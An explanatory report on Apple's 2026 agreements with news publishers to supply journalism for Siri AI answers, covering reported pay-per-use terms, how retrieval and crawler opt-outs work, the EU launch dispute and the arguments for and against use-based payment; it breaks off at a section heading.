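# Apple's talks and deals with news publishers for Siri AI

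## What Apple proposed in August 2026 and what it signed in November

Siri AI is the rebuilt version of Apple's voice assistant. Apple (2026) introduced it in June as a conversational assistant with up-to-date answers on almost any topic, and released it in beta that autumn with version 27 of its operating systems. On 30 November 2026, Apple announced that it had signed agreements with more than twenty news publishers, including the Associated Press, the BBC and CNN, that let Siri AI use their journalism in its answers. Apple gave no financial details, according to Telecompaper's *Apple signs up news publishers to support Siri AI responses*.

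Most public information about the money comes from unnamed people who spoke to The Wall Street Journal in August and to The Information, a technology news site, in November. Other outlets have since repeated both reports, and several of the figures are less precise than they appear.

### The Journal's report of 12 August

Alexandra Bruell first reported the talks in The Wall Street Journal on 12 August, according to The Next Web's *Apple wants to pay publishers per use, not per year*. Citing people familiar with the matter, she wrote that Apple had spent recent months approaching publishers about multiyear agreements that would give Siri AI access to current news. Apple declined to comment to the Journal. Bruell's report did not name the publishers, according to Engadget's *Apple is reportedly turning to publishers for help with Siri AI*.

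Mendes, in *Apple seeks publisher deals to give Siri AI better access*, quoted Bruell's passage about payment. Apple had proposed a "variable compensation plan", under which it would pay partner publishers (those that sign a Siri AI agreement) when it used their content. It had also discussed a "possible nine-figure budget" for the payments. Bruell attributed both points to "some of the people", so not all of her sources described the payments. She did not report that Apple had approved the budget.

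Nine figures means anything from $100 million to $999 million, a range so wide that it is nearly useless to a publisher trying to estimate what it might earn. The quoted passage also gives no time period. A $300 million budget could cover one year, or it could cover five years at an average of $60 million a year.

The Journal's wording supports a single nine-figure budget for all the payments, and The Next Web also read it as a ceiling on the whole programme. Other outlets began to report the figure differently almost at once. PhoneArena called it a "$100+ million deal" and explained nine figures as "hundreds of millions of dollars", which leaves out the bottom of the range. *Apple Eyes 9-Figure Deals to Pay Publishers for AI Content* (Katz, 2026) correctly described one budget, but its headline applied the nine figures to the deals. By the end of November, *Apple brings CNN, BBC and AP journalism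 into Siri AI* (2026), from Inquisitr, an outlet that produces its stories with AI tools, reported that Apple was preparing to offer "some publishers nine-figure deals". Ten such deals would cost at least a billion dollars, more than any nine-figure budget could cover.

The Journal's owner, News Corp, has a commercial agreement to supply news through Apple's services, as the Journal noted in its report. The Journal was also among the first titles on Apple News+, the subscription service for newspapers and magazines that Apple launched in 2019. News Corp therefore stands to gain or lose from the price Apple sets for news. This is little reason to doubt the report, though, because Bruell's central claim was that Apple wanted deals of this kind, and Apple announced them less than four months later.

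### How the proposal differed from the 2023 talks

Apple had approached publishers with an AI offer before. In December 2023, The New York Times reported that Apple was discussing multiyear deals worth at least $50 million with Condé Nast, NBC News and IAC, which then owned *People* and *Better Homes & Gardens*. Apple wanted to license archives of news articles for training, according to MacRumors' *Apple Wants to Partner With Major Publishers to Train AI*.

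Before anyone asks a model a question, training adjusts its internal numbers using a body of text. The model has no information about events after training ends. In retrieval, the system looks up documents when a user asks a question and gives them to the model to answer from. An assistant needs to retrieve a good article to tell a user who won last night's election.

A publisher can license its content for either activity, letting the buyer use it in stated ways, usually for payment. OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and others have signed deals that cover training, real-time information or both, according to PCMag's *Siri AI Needs Access to the News*.

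Most of these companies pay a guaranteed fee, which is set in advance and owed however much of the content they use. In August 2026 Apple proposed pay per use, which bases the payment on how often answers use a publisher's content. Several accounts of the Journal's report mention this difference. MacRumors' *Apple in Talks to Pay Publishers for News Content to Power Siri* (2026), for example, contrasted Apple's plan with the set fees of typical AI deals.

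The change in what Apple wanted to buy helps explain the change in how it wanted to pay. A company that trains on an entire archive has no practical way to tell which articles contributed to which answer, so a lump sum is the obvious way to pay. Retrieval fetches particular articles for particular questions, so the company can count how often it uses each one, which makes payment by use a natural proposal.

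Some publishers were "lukewarm" about Apple's 2023 offer because they found its terms too broad and Apple was vague about how it would apply generative AI to news. Others were pleased that Apple had asked permission, since rivals were training on published articles without it. The 2026 proposal partly addressed the first group's complaint by tying payment to a specific activity, answering questions about current events. Apple's motive was also clearer. MacRumors pointed out that an earlier Apple feature had produced false news headlines, so the company had good reason to want accurate ones.

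It is not entirely clear whether the 2023 talks ended in contracts. The Journal reported in August that Apple had already struck deals that included training rights, but Mendes, MacRumors and Engadget did not name the publishers when they relayed the report. Those deals may have come from the 2023 talks or been separate. The list Apple published in November 2026 includes Condé Nast and People Inc., the publisher of *People*, but not NBC News.

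### The announcement of 30 November

In its announcement, Apple described "commercial partnerships" with a broad range of news publishers. Siri AI would use "past and real-time reporting" from selected publications in its broad world knowledge responses, Apple's term for answers to general questions rather than questions about the user's own messages or plans. The Journal had described talks about current news and information, but the agreements Apple announced also cover older reporting.

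Apple also promised source links, which users can tap to open the pages an answer drew on and keep reading on the publisher's own platform. In mid-August, Apple had confirmed that Siri AI could fetch current information from the web but had not yet explained publicly how answers would cite or link to publishers, according to TechRepublic's *Apple in Talks to Pay Publishers for Siri AI Content* (2026). Such links matter to publishers because they are already losing referrals (visits from links on other sites) as search engines roll out AI-generated answers, as Reuters' *Apple Taps News Publishers to Power Responses From Siri AI* (2026) noted.

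Apple named 21 publishers. Twelve are American:

| Country | News agencies and broadcasters | Newspapers | Magazines and websites |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Associated Press, CNN, Newsmax | Los Angeles Times, The Washington Post, USA TODAY Co. | The Atlantic, Axios, Condé Nast, Hearst, People Inc., Sports Illustrated |
| United Kingdom | BBC | The Guardian, The Telegraph | |
| Canada | | The Globe and Mail, Postmedia, Toronto Star | |
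| Australia | Australian Broadcasting Corporation | | |
| New Zealand | RNZ (Radio New Zealand) | | |
| South Korea | | The Chosun Daily | |

The deals cover more journalism than the count of 21 suggests, because several of the names are groups. Hearst owns newspapers as well as magazines. USA TODAY Co., formerly Gannett, has more than 200 local newsrooms, and Apple named four of its papers: The Arizona Republic, The Detroit News, The Indianapolis Star and The Tennessean. Apple did not specify which Condé Nast, Hearst and People Inc. titles take part.

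When the talks had only been reported, The Next Web argued that the first thing to watch was who signed, because a programme without a wire service or a national daily would be worth very little to Siri. The November list includes both the Associated Press, whose reports other news organisations republish, and national papers in several countries. It also includes three public broadcasters, in Britain, Australia and New Zealand.

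Apple's list does not include The New York Times, The Wall Street Journal or any other News Corp title. The list ends with "and many more", and Apple says additional publishers are to come, so a missing publisher may have signed without being named, may still be negotiating, or may never have had an offer. The Times may also have refused, since it is suing OpenAI and Microsoft over the use of its work. Only a statement from the publisher or from Apple would confirm the reason for an absence.

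Siri AI works in English, French, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese and Spanish, yet Apple named no publisher from Japan, Latin America or the European Union. In the EU, Siri AI is unavailable on iPhones, iPads and Apple Watches while Apple and the EU look for what the company calls "a path forward". Apple said it would sign more global and regional publishers to supply locally relevant news as the assistant reaches more users, so the first list probably reflects where Siri AI already has an audience.

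Some of the publishers confirmed the arrangement. Michael Reed, the chief executive of USA TODAY Co., described it as an extension of a relationship that already covers Apple News, Apple News+, podcasts and the App Store, according to Inquisitr. A CNN spokesperson said the agreement fitted the network's strategy of protecting its intellectual property, and that CNN had several other commercial AI partnerships. Peter Archer of the BBC wrote about the growing need for trusted, impartial journalism as people turn to AI services for news. None of them mentioned a price in the remarks Inquisitr quoted.

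### What Apple pays, and on what terms

Apple's only description of its payments to publishers was the word "commercial." It did not say that it pays by use, that there is a pool, or how long the agreements last, and it did not mention training. Scire (2026) wrote in *Apple will pay publishers to feature news in Siri AI answers* that Apple would "reportedly" pay by use and that the company had not responded to a request for comment.

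The best evidence on payment is The Information's *Apple Pays Publishers From a Revenue Pool to Improve its Siri AI*, which cites two people familiar with the deals. They said Apple has set aside money to pay publishers according to how much it uses their content. This is usually called a payment pool, a single sum that Apple divides among all its partner publishers.

Under a pool, unlike a fixed price per article, a publisher's payment depends partly on how much Siri AI uses other publishers' work. If Siri AI used the BBC's reporting as often in March as in February but used everyone else's twice as often, the BBC's share of the pool would fall. The Information's wording would also fit a set rate per use that Apple pays until the money runs out. In that case, the BBC would earn the same in both months as long as the money lasted.

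Inquisitr cautioned that nobody yet knew whether the reported payment schemes applied to the final deals. That caution applies more to the Journal's report, which described a proposal during negotiations, than to The Information's, which came out after the announcement and cited two sources describing the deals themselves. The two reports may share sources, and neither outlet has published a contract. But both outlets reported pay per use, three and a half months apart, and the publishers very probably signed deals on that basis.

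The size of the pool is much shakier. Thesis9's *Why Is Apple Paying News Publishers for Siri AI?* (2026), an explainer from the day after the announcement, collected two figures:

- Macworld described a fixed pool with a reported budget of $100 million, and credited The Information. The public summary of The Information's report mentions the pool but gives no size for it, so this number rests on Macworld's account.
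- India Today gave at least $100 million and possibly far more, and credited the Journal's August report. This is almost certainly just "nine-figure" in other words, and adds no new information.

The figures are compatible, since $100 million is the smallest nine-digit sum. The total is $100 million if Macworld is right, but it could be nearly ten times that if the Journal's phrase is the only reliable information. Neither figure comes with a time period, so even a firm $100 million could cover one year or the whole multiyear term.

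According to Thesis9, India Today also reported that publishers can leave if the deal does not work for them financially, and that they can stop Apple from training models on their stories while still appearing in Siri AI's answers. These contract terms would matter a good deal if they are real, but Thesis9 gave no source earlier than India Today for either one and could not confirm them with Apple or the publishers.

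A right to leave would make a multiyear agreement with no guaranteed fee much less risky, since a publisher that earned next to nothing could end it. A right to refuse training matters only if Apple could otherwise train on the stories. So if India Today is correct, the agreements may well allow training unless a publisher objects. They would then resemble the 2023 proposal more than the talk of paying by use suggests.

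Apple also has not explained what counts as a use. It might count an article whenever Siri AI fetches it, or only when the finished answer links to it, and a publisher could earn much more under one rule than the other. The Next Web wrote that the money depends on this missing definition.

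## How Siri AI finds and uses a news article

Siri AI could fetch an article and then write an answer that doesn't link to it, because fetching and linking are separate steps. When a user asks an iPhone "what happened in the election today?", the assistant has to recognise that the question needs current information, search for pages, choose among them, pass their text to a model, write the answer and attach source links. Apple has documented parts of this process, and the best guide to the rest is how retrieval systems generally work.

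Without retrieval, a model trained in the spring could only guess the result of an autumn election. Its training text may include plenty about the candidates and the polls, so the guess could be fluent and hard for a user to tell from a report. Retraining the model daily would be slow and expensive, and would still miss a result declared ten minutes ago.

### From the question to the answer

The request first reaches software on the phone that Apple calls the System Orchestrator. Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software engineering, described it at a June press briefing, transcribed in 9to5Mac's *Craig Federighi details Apple’s collaboration with Google for Siri AI*. The orchestrator can draw on apps, personal content and what is on the screen. For current events, Federighi said, Siri AI bases its responses on Apple's World Knowledge Service, which the company has built over many years.

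Apple has therefore confirmed where an election question goes, but not how the software recognises one. Such systems usually have a model label the request or let the model call a search tool when needed, and Siri AI probably works in a similar way. The word "today" makes this example easy, but "Who is the mayor?" is harder because the model may have an outdated answer from training.

Apple's *Search & Privacy*, dated 26 October 2026, describes part of the search step. When Siri searches the web, the request "or a subset of it" may go to Apple, which may store it. Bloomberg Government's *Apple Downplays Concerns Google AI Models Will Undermine Privacy* (2026) quoted Federighi as saying of users' requests in June, "They're never stored." His assurance seems to conflict with the October policy but appears to cover a different system. Federighi was describing the servers that run the models,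 while the policy covers web searches, which Apple says it does not link to a user's account.

At least some of the pages come from Applebot, Apple's crawler, which fetches web pages automatically. Apple says in its guide for website owners that it may use Applebot's data to answer world knowledge questions in Siri. A fairly safe inference is that this data makes up much of the World Knowledge Service. Federighi said that Apple does not use Google Search as "the foundation" of the system, so Apple may still use outside search tools to a smaller extent.

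Apple's index may be much smaller than Google's. PPC Land, a marketing trade publication, cited figures from Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites. Over two months, Google's crawler reached almost 15 times as many different web addresses as Applebot. The figures predate Siri AI's release, and Apple has since greatly expanded the pool of IP addresses it lists for Applebot.

Apple's guide also lists factors that may affect how it ranks web results:

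- how users engage with the results
- how well a page matches the search terms
- the number and quality of links from other pages
- the user's approximate location
- the design of the page

Apple does not say how much each factor counts or whether the same ranking chooses the pages for Siri AI's answers. These factors alone would work badly for breaking news, since an article published ten minutes ago has few links and little engagement, so Siri AI very likely also uses how recent a page is. It might favour partner publishers too, which would directly affect what they earn, but Apple has not said whether it does.

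Next, the system gives the model text from the chosen pages. Apple says it may use crawled material as "additional context and up-to-date content" when a model generates an answer, but it does not specify how much of an article the model receives. Retrieval systems commonly split documents into passages and give the model only the most relevant ones, so Siri AI might use only three paragraphs of a long election report.

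The model then writes an answer from those passages, and Siri AI adds the source links. Apple's guide says only that answers "may include" links, which is weaker than the promise Apple made in November. Apple has not explained how the software chooses which pages to link. It could link every page it gave the model, or only those that support a sentence in the answer. Apple's privacy policy allows the company to share aggregated data with publishers about the websites it used, so it presumably keeps some record of this, though it has not defined what counts as a paid use.

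### Which models write the answer

On 12 January 2026, Apple and Google announced a multiyear collaboration in a joint statement (Google, 2026). The next generation of Apple's AI models, called Apple Foundation Models, would be "based on" Google's Gemini models and cloud technology. The companies gave no price.

Five months later, Federighi told reporters that "the amount of the Google Assistant we use is none." Both statements can be true because Google's technology helped Apple make its models, but Siri AI does not send questions to the Gemini models that Google offers its own customers.

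At the briefing, Amar Subramanya, Apple's vice president of AI, said that Apple trained four of its five new models on proprietary data and refined them using outputs from Gemini. MacRumors' *Apple's New AI Models Contain 'None' of Google's Gemini Assistant* (2026) described this as distillation, meaning training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Subramanya said less about the fifth and most capable model, AFM 3 Cloud Pro, but claimed that its quality was similar to that of Google's best models. It may contain more of Gemini than the others do. PPC Land's statement that Apple had confirmed Siri AI "runs on Google Gemini models" goes further than anything in Apple's own documents.

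The five models run in three places, according to Apple's technical description:

| Where the model runs | Models | Work |
|---|---|---|
| The user's device | AFM 3 Core and AFM 3 Core Advanced | Simpler requests, dictation and expressive voices |
| Servers with Apple's own chips | AFM 3 Cloud and ADM 3 Cloud | General requests that need a larger model; images |
| NVIDIA chips in Google's data centres | AFM 3 Cloud Pro | Complex reasoning and tasks in which the model operates other software |

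The on-device models are small. AFM 3 Core has 3 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. AFM 3 Core Advanced has 20 billion but activates only 1 to 4 billion of them at a time so it can run on a phone.

Both groups of servers belong to Private Cloud Compute, Apple's system for processing requests without storing them or letting anyone, including Apple, read them. Apple extended it to Google's data centres this year. Google supplies the buildings and much of the equipment, but Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* states that Apple keeps complete control of the software and that its devices trust only software it has approved. Apple said it would phase in the full set of protections in Google's data centres over a summer preview period. InfoQ (2026) noted that Apple's own servers continue to run alongside those at Google.

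Apple has not disclosed which model handles a news question. Subramanya said the goal was to match each request to "the model that provides the best response at the lowest latency", according to Claims Journal's *Apple Downplays Concerns Using Google AI Models Will Undermine Privacy* (2026). A short summary of an election result probably doesn't need Apple's most capable model, so AFM 3 Cloud seems most likely. A request to compare the result with the last five elections and draft an email about it might go to Google's data centres. In either case, Apple's own service would do most or all of the work of finding the articles.

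### What a licence could add to web search

Siri AI could answer the election question without any publisher deals, using pages that are free to read and open to Applebot. Apple has not explained how its partners' articles reach the assistant, so the benefits of a licence mostly have to be inferred from the limits of crawling.

The clearest benefit of a licence is access to text behind a paywall. Publishers can mark a page as not free to read, and Apple says in its guide that it does not use such pages as context for AI answers. The marking covers the whole page, so a publisher cannot use it to offer the opening paragraphs and withhold the rest. If a newspaper marks most of its articles this way, a licence could give Siri AI access to most of its journalism.

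A licence could also make the news arrive faster if it included a direct feed, because the publisher would send Apple each article as it came out. A crawler has to revisit a site to discover a new article, and Applebot slows down when a site responds slowly or returns errors. News sites are most likely to have these problems on nights when millions of people want the same result.

A feed could also provide cleaner text than a web page, which mixes the story with menus and advertising. Applebot may not read a page properly if the site blocks the scripts that display it. A feed can label the headline, publication time and any correction, which would help Siri AI replace a wrong early vote count with the right one.

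Apple's agreements also cover past reporting, which would help Siri AI answer a follow-up question such as "How did this district vote last time?" Older articles are often behind a paywall or hard to find by following links.

A publisher whose site is free and open to Applebot has much less new text to sell to Apple. Apple would be paying mainly for speed, cleaner data and permission, and the value of that permission depends partly on whether copyright law requires it.

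### What a publisher can withhold

Publishers that don't want a deal have several technical controls. The oldest is robots.txt, a file in which a website tells crawlers which pages they may fetch or use. Apple says that Applebot follows these instructions in its general search crawling. The other controls work on pages that Applebot has already fetched:

| Control | What it stops | What it leaves open |
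|---|---|---|
| A robots.txt rule against Applebot | New visits by Applebot to the pages covered | Copies of the story on other sites, and possibly copies Apple already has |
| The "nosnippet" tag on a page | Use of the page in AI answers, and its description in search results | Crawling, a search result with only the page's title, and training |
| The paywall marking | Use of the page in AI answers | Crawling, search results and training |
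| A robots.txt rule against Applebot-Extended | Training of Apple's general-purpose models | Crawling, search results and use in AI answers |

Applebot-Extended is a name that a publisher can put in robots.txt to tell Apple not to train on what Applebot collects. Although it looks like the name of a second crawler, it never visits a page. If a newspaper blocks only Applebot-Extended, Siri AI can still use its free articles to answer questions.

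India Today reported that partner publishers can refuse training and still appear in Siri AI's answers. This contract term adds little for articles on the open web, because any website can already do the same by blocking Applebot-Extended in its robots.txt file. The term would matter for articles that a publisher sends to Apple directly, since robots.txt rules apply only to what Applebot crawls.

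The defaults favour Apple. If a site's robots.txt has rules for Google's crawler but none for Applebot, Applebot follows Google's rules. A publisher that allows Google's crawler because it needs the search traffic therefore allows Applebot too, perhaps without having thought about it. According to PPC Land, a site that has never named Applebot-Extended has allowed training by default. In 2024 the data journalist Ben Welsh checked 1,167 mostly English-language news sites and found that 294, about a quarter, blocked Applebot-Extended, while 53% blocked OpenAI's crawler. Those figures predate Siri AI, and more publishers may have noticed the setting since.

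Refusing to appear in AI answers also makes a news site less visible in Apple's ordinary search results. A free site that uses "nosnippet" appears there with a title but no description, and one that blocks Applebot altogether loses even more visibility in Spotlight, Siri and Safari. PPC Land cites research from Rutgers and Wharton which found that news publishers that blocked AI crawlers lost roughly 7% of their weekly traffic within six weeks. The research covers AI crawlers in general, so the loss from blocking Applebot alone could be quite different.

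None of these controls can remove what a model has already learned from an article. They also work only if the crawler's owner chooses to respect them, because robots.txt has no legal force of its own. A publisher can get firmer protection from a service that blocks the crawler's connection. Cloudflare planned to start blocking by default on 15 September 2026, for pages with advertising on websites new to its network. It named Applebot among the crawlers affected, because Apple uses the same crawler for search and training.

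### Who can ask the question

Partner publishers can earn from use only where people have Siri AI. Apple released it in English on 14 September 2026 and added five more languages on 26 October, following the plan reported in Engadget's *Siri AI will be available in French, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese and Spanish*. It is still a beta, and children under 13 cannot use it. On phones, it needs an iPhone 15 Pro or any model from the iPhone 16 onwards. When Apple (2026) introduced the assistant in June, it said it would not release it in China until it had worked through the regulatory requirements there.

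In a September support page, Apple said it would introduce usage limits "in the future". By the November announcement, it limited each person's daily use of features that rely on its server models, including Siri AI, and planned to offer more access for a fee. Apple hasn't published the limits, which vary with demand and the complexity of the request. Under its terms of use, a feature may stop working or lose some functions once a user reaches the limit. A low limit would hold down publishers' earnings if Apple pays a set rate per use, but it would matter less if Apple divides a fixed pool.

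The largest gap in Siri AI's availability is the European Union, where it works on Macs and the Vision Pro headset but not on iPhones, iPads or Apple Watches. Apple blames the Digital Markets Act (DMA), an EU law that requires the largest technology platforms to give competitors fair access. In *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026), Apple argues that, as regulators interpret the law, launching Siri AI would require it to give any rival assistant direct access to users' private data and control over their apps. Apple proposed launching Siri AI while introducing, over 18 months, software called Trusted System Agent that would stand between rival assistants and the device. It says the European Commission refused.

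The Commission, which enforces the DMA, blames Apple for the delay. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said that "absolutely nothing in the DMA" prevents Apple from launching new products, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout* (2026). He also said that Apple had failed to develop an acceptable way for rival assistants to work with its devices and had asked for an exemption instead, according to MacRumors' *EU Says Decision Not to Launch Siri AI in Europe Is Apple's* (2026).

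The law doesn't ban Siri AI, as Regnier says, but launching it would create obligations to Apple's rivals, as Apple says. They disagree about whether Apple made a serious offer. Under the 18-month plan, Siri AI would have had abilities that its rivals lacked for part of that time, which Apple could call a gradual rollout and the Commission a temporary exemption. That may explain why their accounts differ. The full proposal is not public, so it's hard to judge whether the security risks justified the delay.

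Both sides have reason to settle. Euronext's *EU says it held constructive talks* reports that Europe as a whole brought in nearly 27% of Apple's sales in its last fiscal year, and that Apple's Tim Cook and the Commission's Henna Virkkunen had a "constructive" call. The Commission was still defending its position in August, when it published a question-and-answer page. *Siri AI en Europe* (Lefebvre, 2026) found that page rather different from Apple's version of events. By the end of November, Apple said it was working constructively with the EU, a milder tone than in June, but it still gave no launch date for Siri AI on iPhones and iPads there.

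## The case for paying publishers by use

Apple and several of its partners have explained why Siri AI should use professional journalism, but they have said much less about why Apple should pay for it by use. Apple did not mention the payment method in its November announcement, and neither did the Associated Press (AP) in its press release. Much of the case for pay per use therefore comes from the reported terms and what each side stands to gain.

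### Apple's reasons

In June, Apple promised that Siri AI would give up-to-date answers on virtually any topic. Somebody has to report the news before an assistant can repeat it. If a city council votes tonight to close a library, Siri AI can report the vote only if someone followed the meeting and wrote it up. In November, Apple said the partnerships would give the assistant "a broad set of up-to-date news sources" and make its responses "even more timely and accurate".

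Apple's partners agree, as one would expect. In *AP news is now available through Siri AI*, the Associated Press' chief revenue officer, Kristin Heitmann, said that "accurate answers start with factual, nonpartisan and independent reporting". Michael Reed of USA TODAY Co. said Apple understands that "accurate answers start with trusted journalism", Inquisitr reported. The similar wording may reflect some shared drafting, though it is also a natural thing for a news company to say.

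Siri AI needs journalism, but this doesn't yet show that Apple needs a licence, because Siri AI can already answer many questions from pages that are free to read. Apple's argument depends on its partners' articles making the answers better than those pages alone would.

Apple has not publicly argued that payment should follow use, but one reason for it is that Siri AI is too new for anyone to know how often people will ask it about the news. To agree on a guaranteed fee now, Apple and a publisher would have to guess. If Apple promised a newspaper $5 million a year, it would pay 10 cents per use if Siri AI used the paper's articles 50 million times that year, but $10 per use if it used them 500,000 times. One side would probably regret the contract. Paying per use lets them sign without first agreeing on a forecast.

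Pay per use also gives a publisher a continuing reason to make its reporting useful to the assistant, for example by sending stories and correcting errors quickly. A publisher with a guaranteed fee has less reason to do this until its contract is up for renewal.

This argument is based on the assumption that the number of uses is a fair measure of what journalism is worth. A football score and a year-long investigation might each count as one use, even though the score is available everywhere and the investigation exists only because one newspaper paid for it. Apple could weight some uses more heavily, but it has not said whether it does.

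A shared pool also suits Apple's plan to sign more publishers. With guaranteed fees, Apple would have to agree a separate price with each publisher, and every new contract would add to the bill. If Apple instead divides a fixed sum by use, as The Information's account suggests, it can add publishers under the same formula without spending more.

The pool argument depends on Apple offering everyone roughly the same terms. If the largest publishers negotiated minimum payments or a better rate, Apple would again be setting separate prices, at least for them. Each new partner could also reduce what the existing ones earn, unless Apple enlarges the pool as publishers join or the newcomers make Siri AI so much more useful that Apple later decides to spend more.

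Apple also presented the partnerships as a continuation of its "long-standing support of the journalism industry". Some publishers have left Apple News+, but the service has brought in meaningful revenue for several news and magazine companies, according to PYMNTS's *Apple Discusses Paying Publishers to Improve Siri* (2026). That record gives publishers some reason to believe that a share of an Apple programme can be worth having.

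Apple probably also wants to reduce its legal risk, though the announcement did not mention this. Thesis9 pointed out that paying for access and linking to the source lower the risk of a lawsuit and give Apple licensed material it can point to. A guaranteed fee would buy the same permission, but a pool may let Apple get permission from many more publishers for the same money.

### Why a publisher would sign

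For a publisher, the simplest argument is that Apple's money comes on top of what it already earns. The newspaper has already paid to report and edit the article, so licensing it to one more company costs little beyond legal and technical work. At least seven of the 21 publishers Apple named already have deals with other AI companies, according to lists in Thesis9 and Inquisitr:

| Apple's partner | Other AI companies with a reported deal |
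|---|---|
| Associated Press | OpenAI, Anthropic |
| The Atlantic | OpenAI |
| Axios | OpenAI |
| Condé Nast | OpenAI |
| CNN | Google, Meta |
| The Guardian | Google |
| USA TODAY Co. | Meta |

A publisher can sell the same journalism more than once. USA TODAY Co. says its multiyear agreement with Meta covers new and archived material from its national and local titles. Its Apple partnership draws on much the same newsrooms. A CNN spokesperson said the network is also talking to other companies.

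A publisher with several such deals can afford to accept an uncertain payment from Apple. If most of its AI income comes from guaranteed fees elsewhere, a bad year with Siri AI would not endanger it. If it turns Apple down, Siri AI might still use its work without paying, because Apple's crawler can already collect a free news site's articles for use in answers unless the site opts out.

Apple's payments will increase publishers' total income only if Siri AI costs them less than Apple pays. A reader who gets the election result from the assistant may not visit the newspaper's site, where the paper would have shown advertising or sold a subscription. Apple's terms must also not lead other AI companies to stop offering guaranteed fees. If OpenAI insisted on paying by use when its contracts came up for renewal, a publisher could gain from Apple and still lose overall.

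Pay per use should be most attractive to publishers that expect Siri AI to use their work heavily. The AP is plausibly one of them. Heitmann called it "the backbone of the information ecosystem" and said it increasingly supplies technology companies as well as media outlets. USA TODAY Co.'s advantage is its range, as it says Siri AI can draw on its journalism for questions about both national headlines and events in a user's hometown.

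If Siri AI became far more popular than expected, both companies would earn more during the contract with a set rate per use, but not with a guaranteed fee. With a fixed pool, a publisher could earn more by increasing its share, but not simply because people asked more questions.

Heavy use leads to higher pay only if Apple credits the right publisher, which is hard because news organisations constantly republish each other's work. When Scire asked Siri AI for the day's top news, one of the two links it gave was to a USA TODAY Co. article on Yahoo News. Apple might credit that use to USA TODAY Co., to Yahoo or to nobody. Apple faces the same choice whenever Siri AI finds an AP report on a local newspaper's website, and the AP's income from Siri AI could depend heavily on what Apple decides.

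### A record of payment and some control

Publishers also want to establish that AI companies should pay when they use journalism. Heitmann said it was crucial for technology companies and the news industry to create commercial models that "both protect intellectual property and provide fair compensation". Apple's agreement gives the AP another example of a large technology company paying for news, though Heitmann did not say that paying by use was the fairest model.

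The News/Media Alliance, a US trade association, reported the partnerships on the day Apple announced them, in *Apple Announces Partnership with News Organizations to Expand access to News Content* (2026). Its position on such deals is clearest in its president Danielle Coffey's comments on earlier ones. When the German publisher Axel Springer signed with OpenAI, Coffey called such arrangements "a good start in setting benchmarks for payment", according to the News/Media Alliance. The association also welcomed reports that the deal included meaningful sums, limits on how OpenAI could display articles, and commitments to credit the source.

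The AI company Anthropic reached a preliminary settlement with authors who had sued it over training. Coffey said in a News/Media Alliance statement that the settlement reflected a growing recognition that AI companies must compensate creators for using their work. She added that large technology companies should work with publishers in a sustainable way "because they need the content we create".

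Apple's deals could strengthen that argument in ways the settlement cannot. The authors' lawsuit was about training, and a company might settle to avoid the cost and risk of a trial. Apple signed its agreements to use articles in answers, without any publicly known lawsuit from these publishers. A publisher negotiating with the maker of another assistant can now say that Apple pays for this use and, if the reports about the pool are right, that it pays more when it uses more.

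Apple has disclosed no prices, which makes its deals less useful as a benchmark. The publishers that signed know their own terms, but confidentiality clauses may prevent them from sharing those terms. The precedent also helps publishers only if the payments are reasonably large. If they are tiny, AI companies could cite the deals as proof that a news article is worth very little.

Editor and Publisher's *Apple strikes AI deals with national, international and local news publishers* called the agreements a significant development but said they raise questions about publishers' negotiating power and whether AI licensing can become a meaningful source of revenue.

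The other main benefit of a contract for a publisher is control over how its articles are used. CNN linked its deal to protecting its intellectual property, and Reed said that Apple values such property. A publisher's technical tools for protecting articles are imprecise, and some have no legal force. But a contract can state which articles Apple may use and for what purpose, and the publisher can sue if Apple breaks it.

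Publishers have had little way of finding out how often an AI service relies on their reporting. PYMNTS argued that Apple's use-based approach could also show them this. A detailed monthly statement might show a newspaper, for example, that Siri AI uses its court reporting far more than its opinion columns. The newspaper could then ask for better terms at renewal or build a case for charging other AI companies.

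This assumes that the contracts contain such rights and that publishers can enforce them. The reported rights to leave and to refuse training are still unconfirmed. Publishers also need a way to check Apple's count, since Apple runs the assistant, records the uses and pays for them. A right to an independent audit of those records would help considerably.

The BBC said it took part because AI services need trusted journalism, which has little to do with money. A public broadcaster exists to inform the public, so it has reason to want its reporting in AI answers even if the payments are small. The same could apply to the public broadcasters in Australia and New Zealand that signed. This argument assumes that users learn more from answers that draw on the broadcasters' reporting. The broadcasters presumably also want users to notice where the information came from.

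### Local and smaller publishers

The case for pay per use may be strongest for publishers that would never get a large guaranteed fee. To offer such a fee, an AI company has to estimate in advance what a publisher's work is worth and negotiate a contract. That effort makes sense for CNN, but for a newspaper with six reporters, the lawyers could cost more than the licence, so the AI company may not make an offer.

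Small publishers can do little about this on their own. According to DW Akademie's *Generative AI is an Existential Threat to Journalism*, media organisations under severe financial pressure find it daunting to take on technology giants individually, and associations can negotiate for them on a larger scale. The News/Media Alliance, which represents more than 2,200 US publishers, has tried to do this. In her statement on the Axel Springer deal, Coffey said the association was working on "an option available to all publishers", and it now lists an AI licensing programme among its member services.

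A pool with standard terms could do a similar job. Apple would pay a small newspaper only if Siri AI used it, so Apple wouldn't need to estimate each paper's value beforehand, and the papers wouldn't need to persuade anyone of it.

Local publishers also have an advantage over national ones because they face less competition on the subjects they cover. Siri AI can choose among dozens of articles about a presidential speech, but perhaps only one newsroom covered a town's vote to close its library. To answer a question about that vote well, Siri AI has to use that newsroom's report or another site's rewrite of it. A local paper might therefore get nearly all the uses on its own subjects, even though far fewer people ask about them.

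Apple's plans for locally relevant news suggest that it wants this kind of journalism. But so far, the four newspapers it has named as local publications all belong to USA TODAY Co., which negotiated as a large national group. The argument for smaller publishers assumes that Apple will also admit independent papers on comparable terms.

It also assumes that people will ask Siri AI enough local questions to produce more than a token payment. Thesis9 expects that a pool based on use could favour large general-news brands over smaller or specialist titles. A small paper could still be better off if it would realistically have no AI income otherwise, provided the payments cover the cost of taking part and Siri AI doesn't draw away too many of its readers.

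## The case for guaranteed fees or for refusing a deal

A publisher that dislikes pay per use can hold out for a guaranteed fee, or it can refuse to license at all, block AI companies' crawlers and perhaps sue. The best-known advocates of these alternatives are Robert Thomson, chief executive of News Corp, and Meredith Kopit Levien, chief executive of The New York Times. Apple has not named either company as a partner. Their remarks below are about other AI companies or the industry in general, so they apply to Apple's offer only by extension.

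### How pay per use moves risk to the publisher

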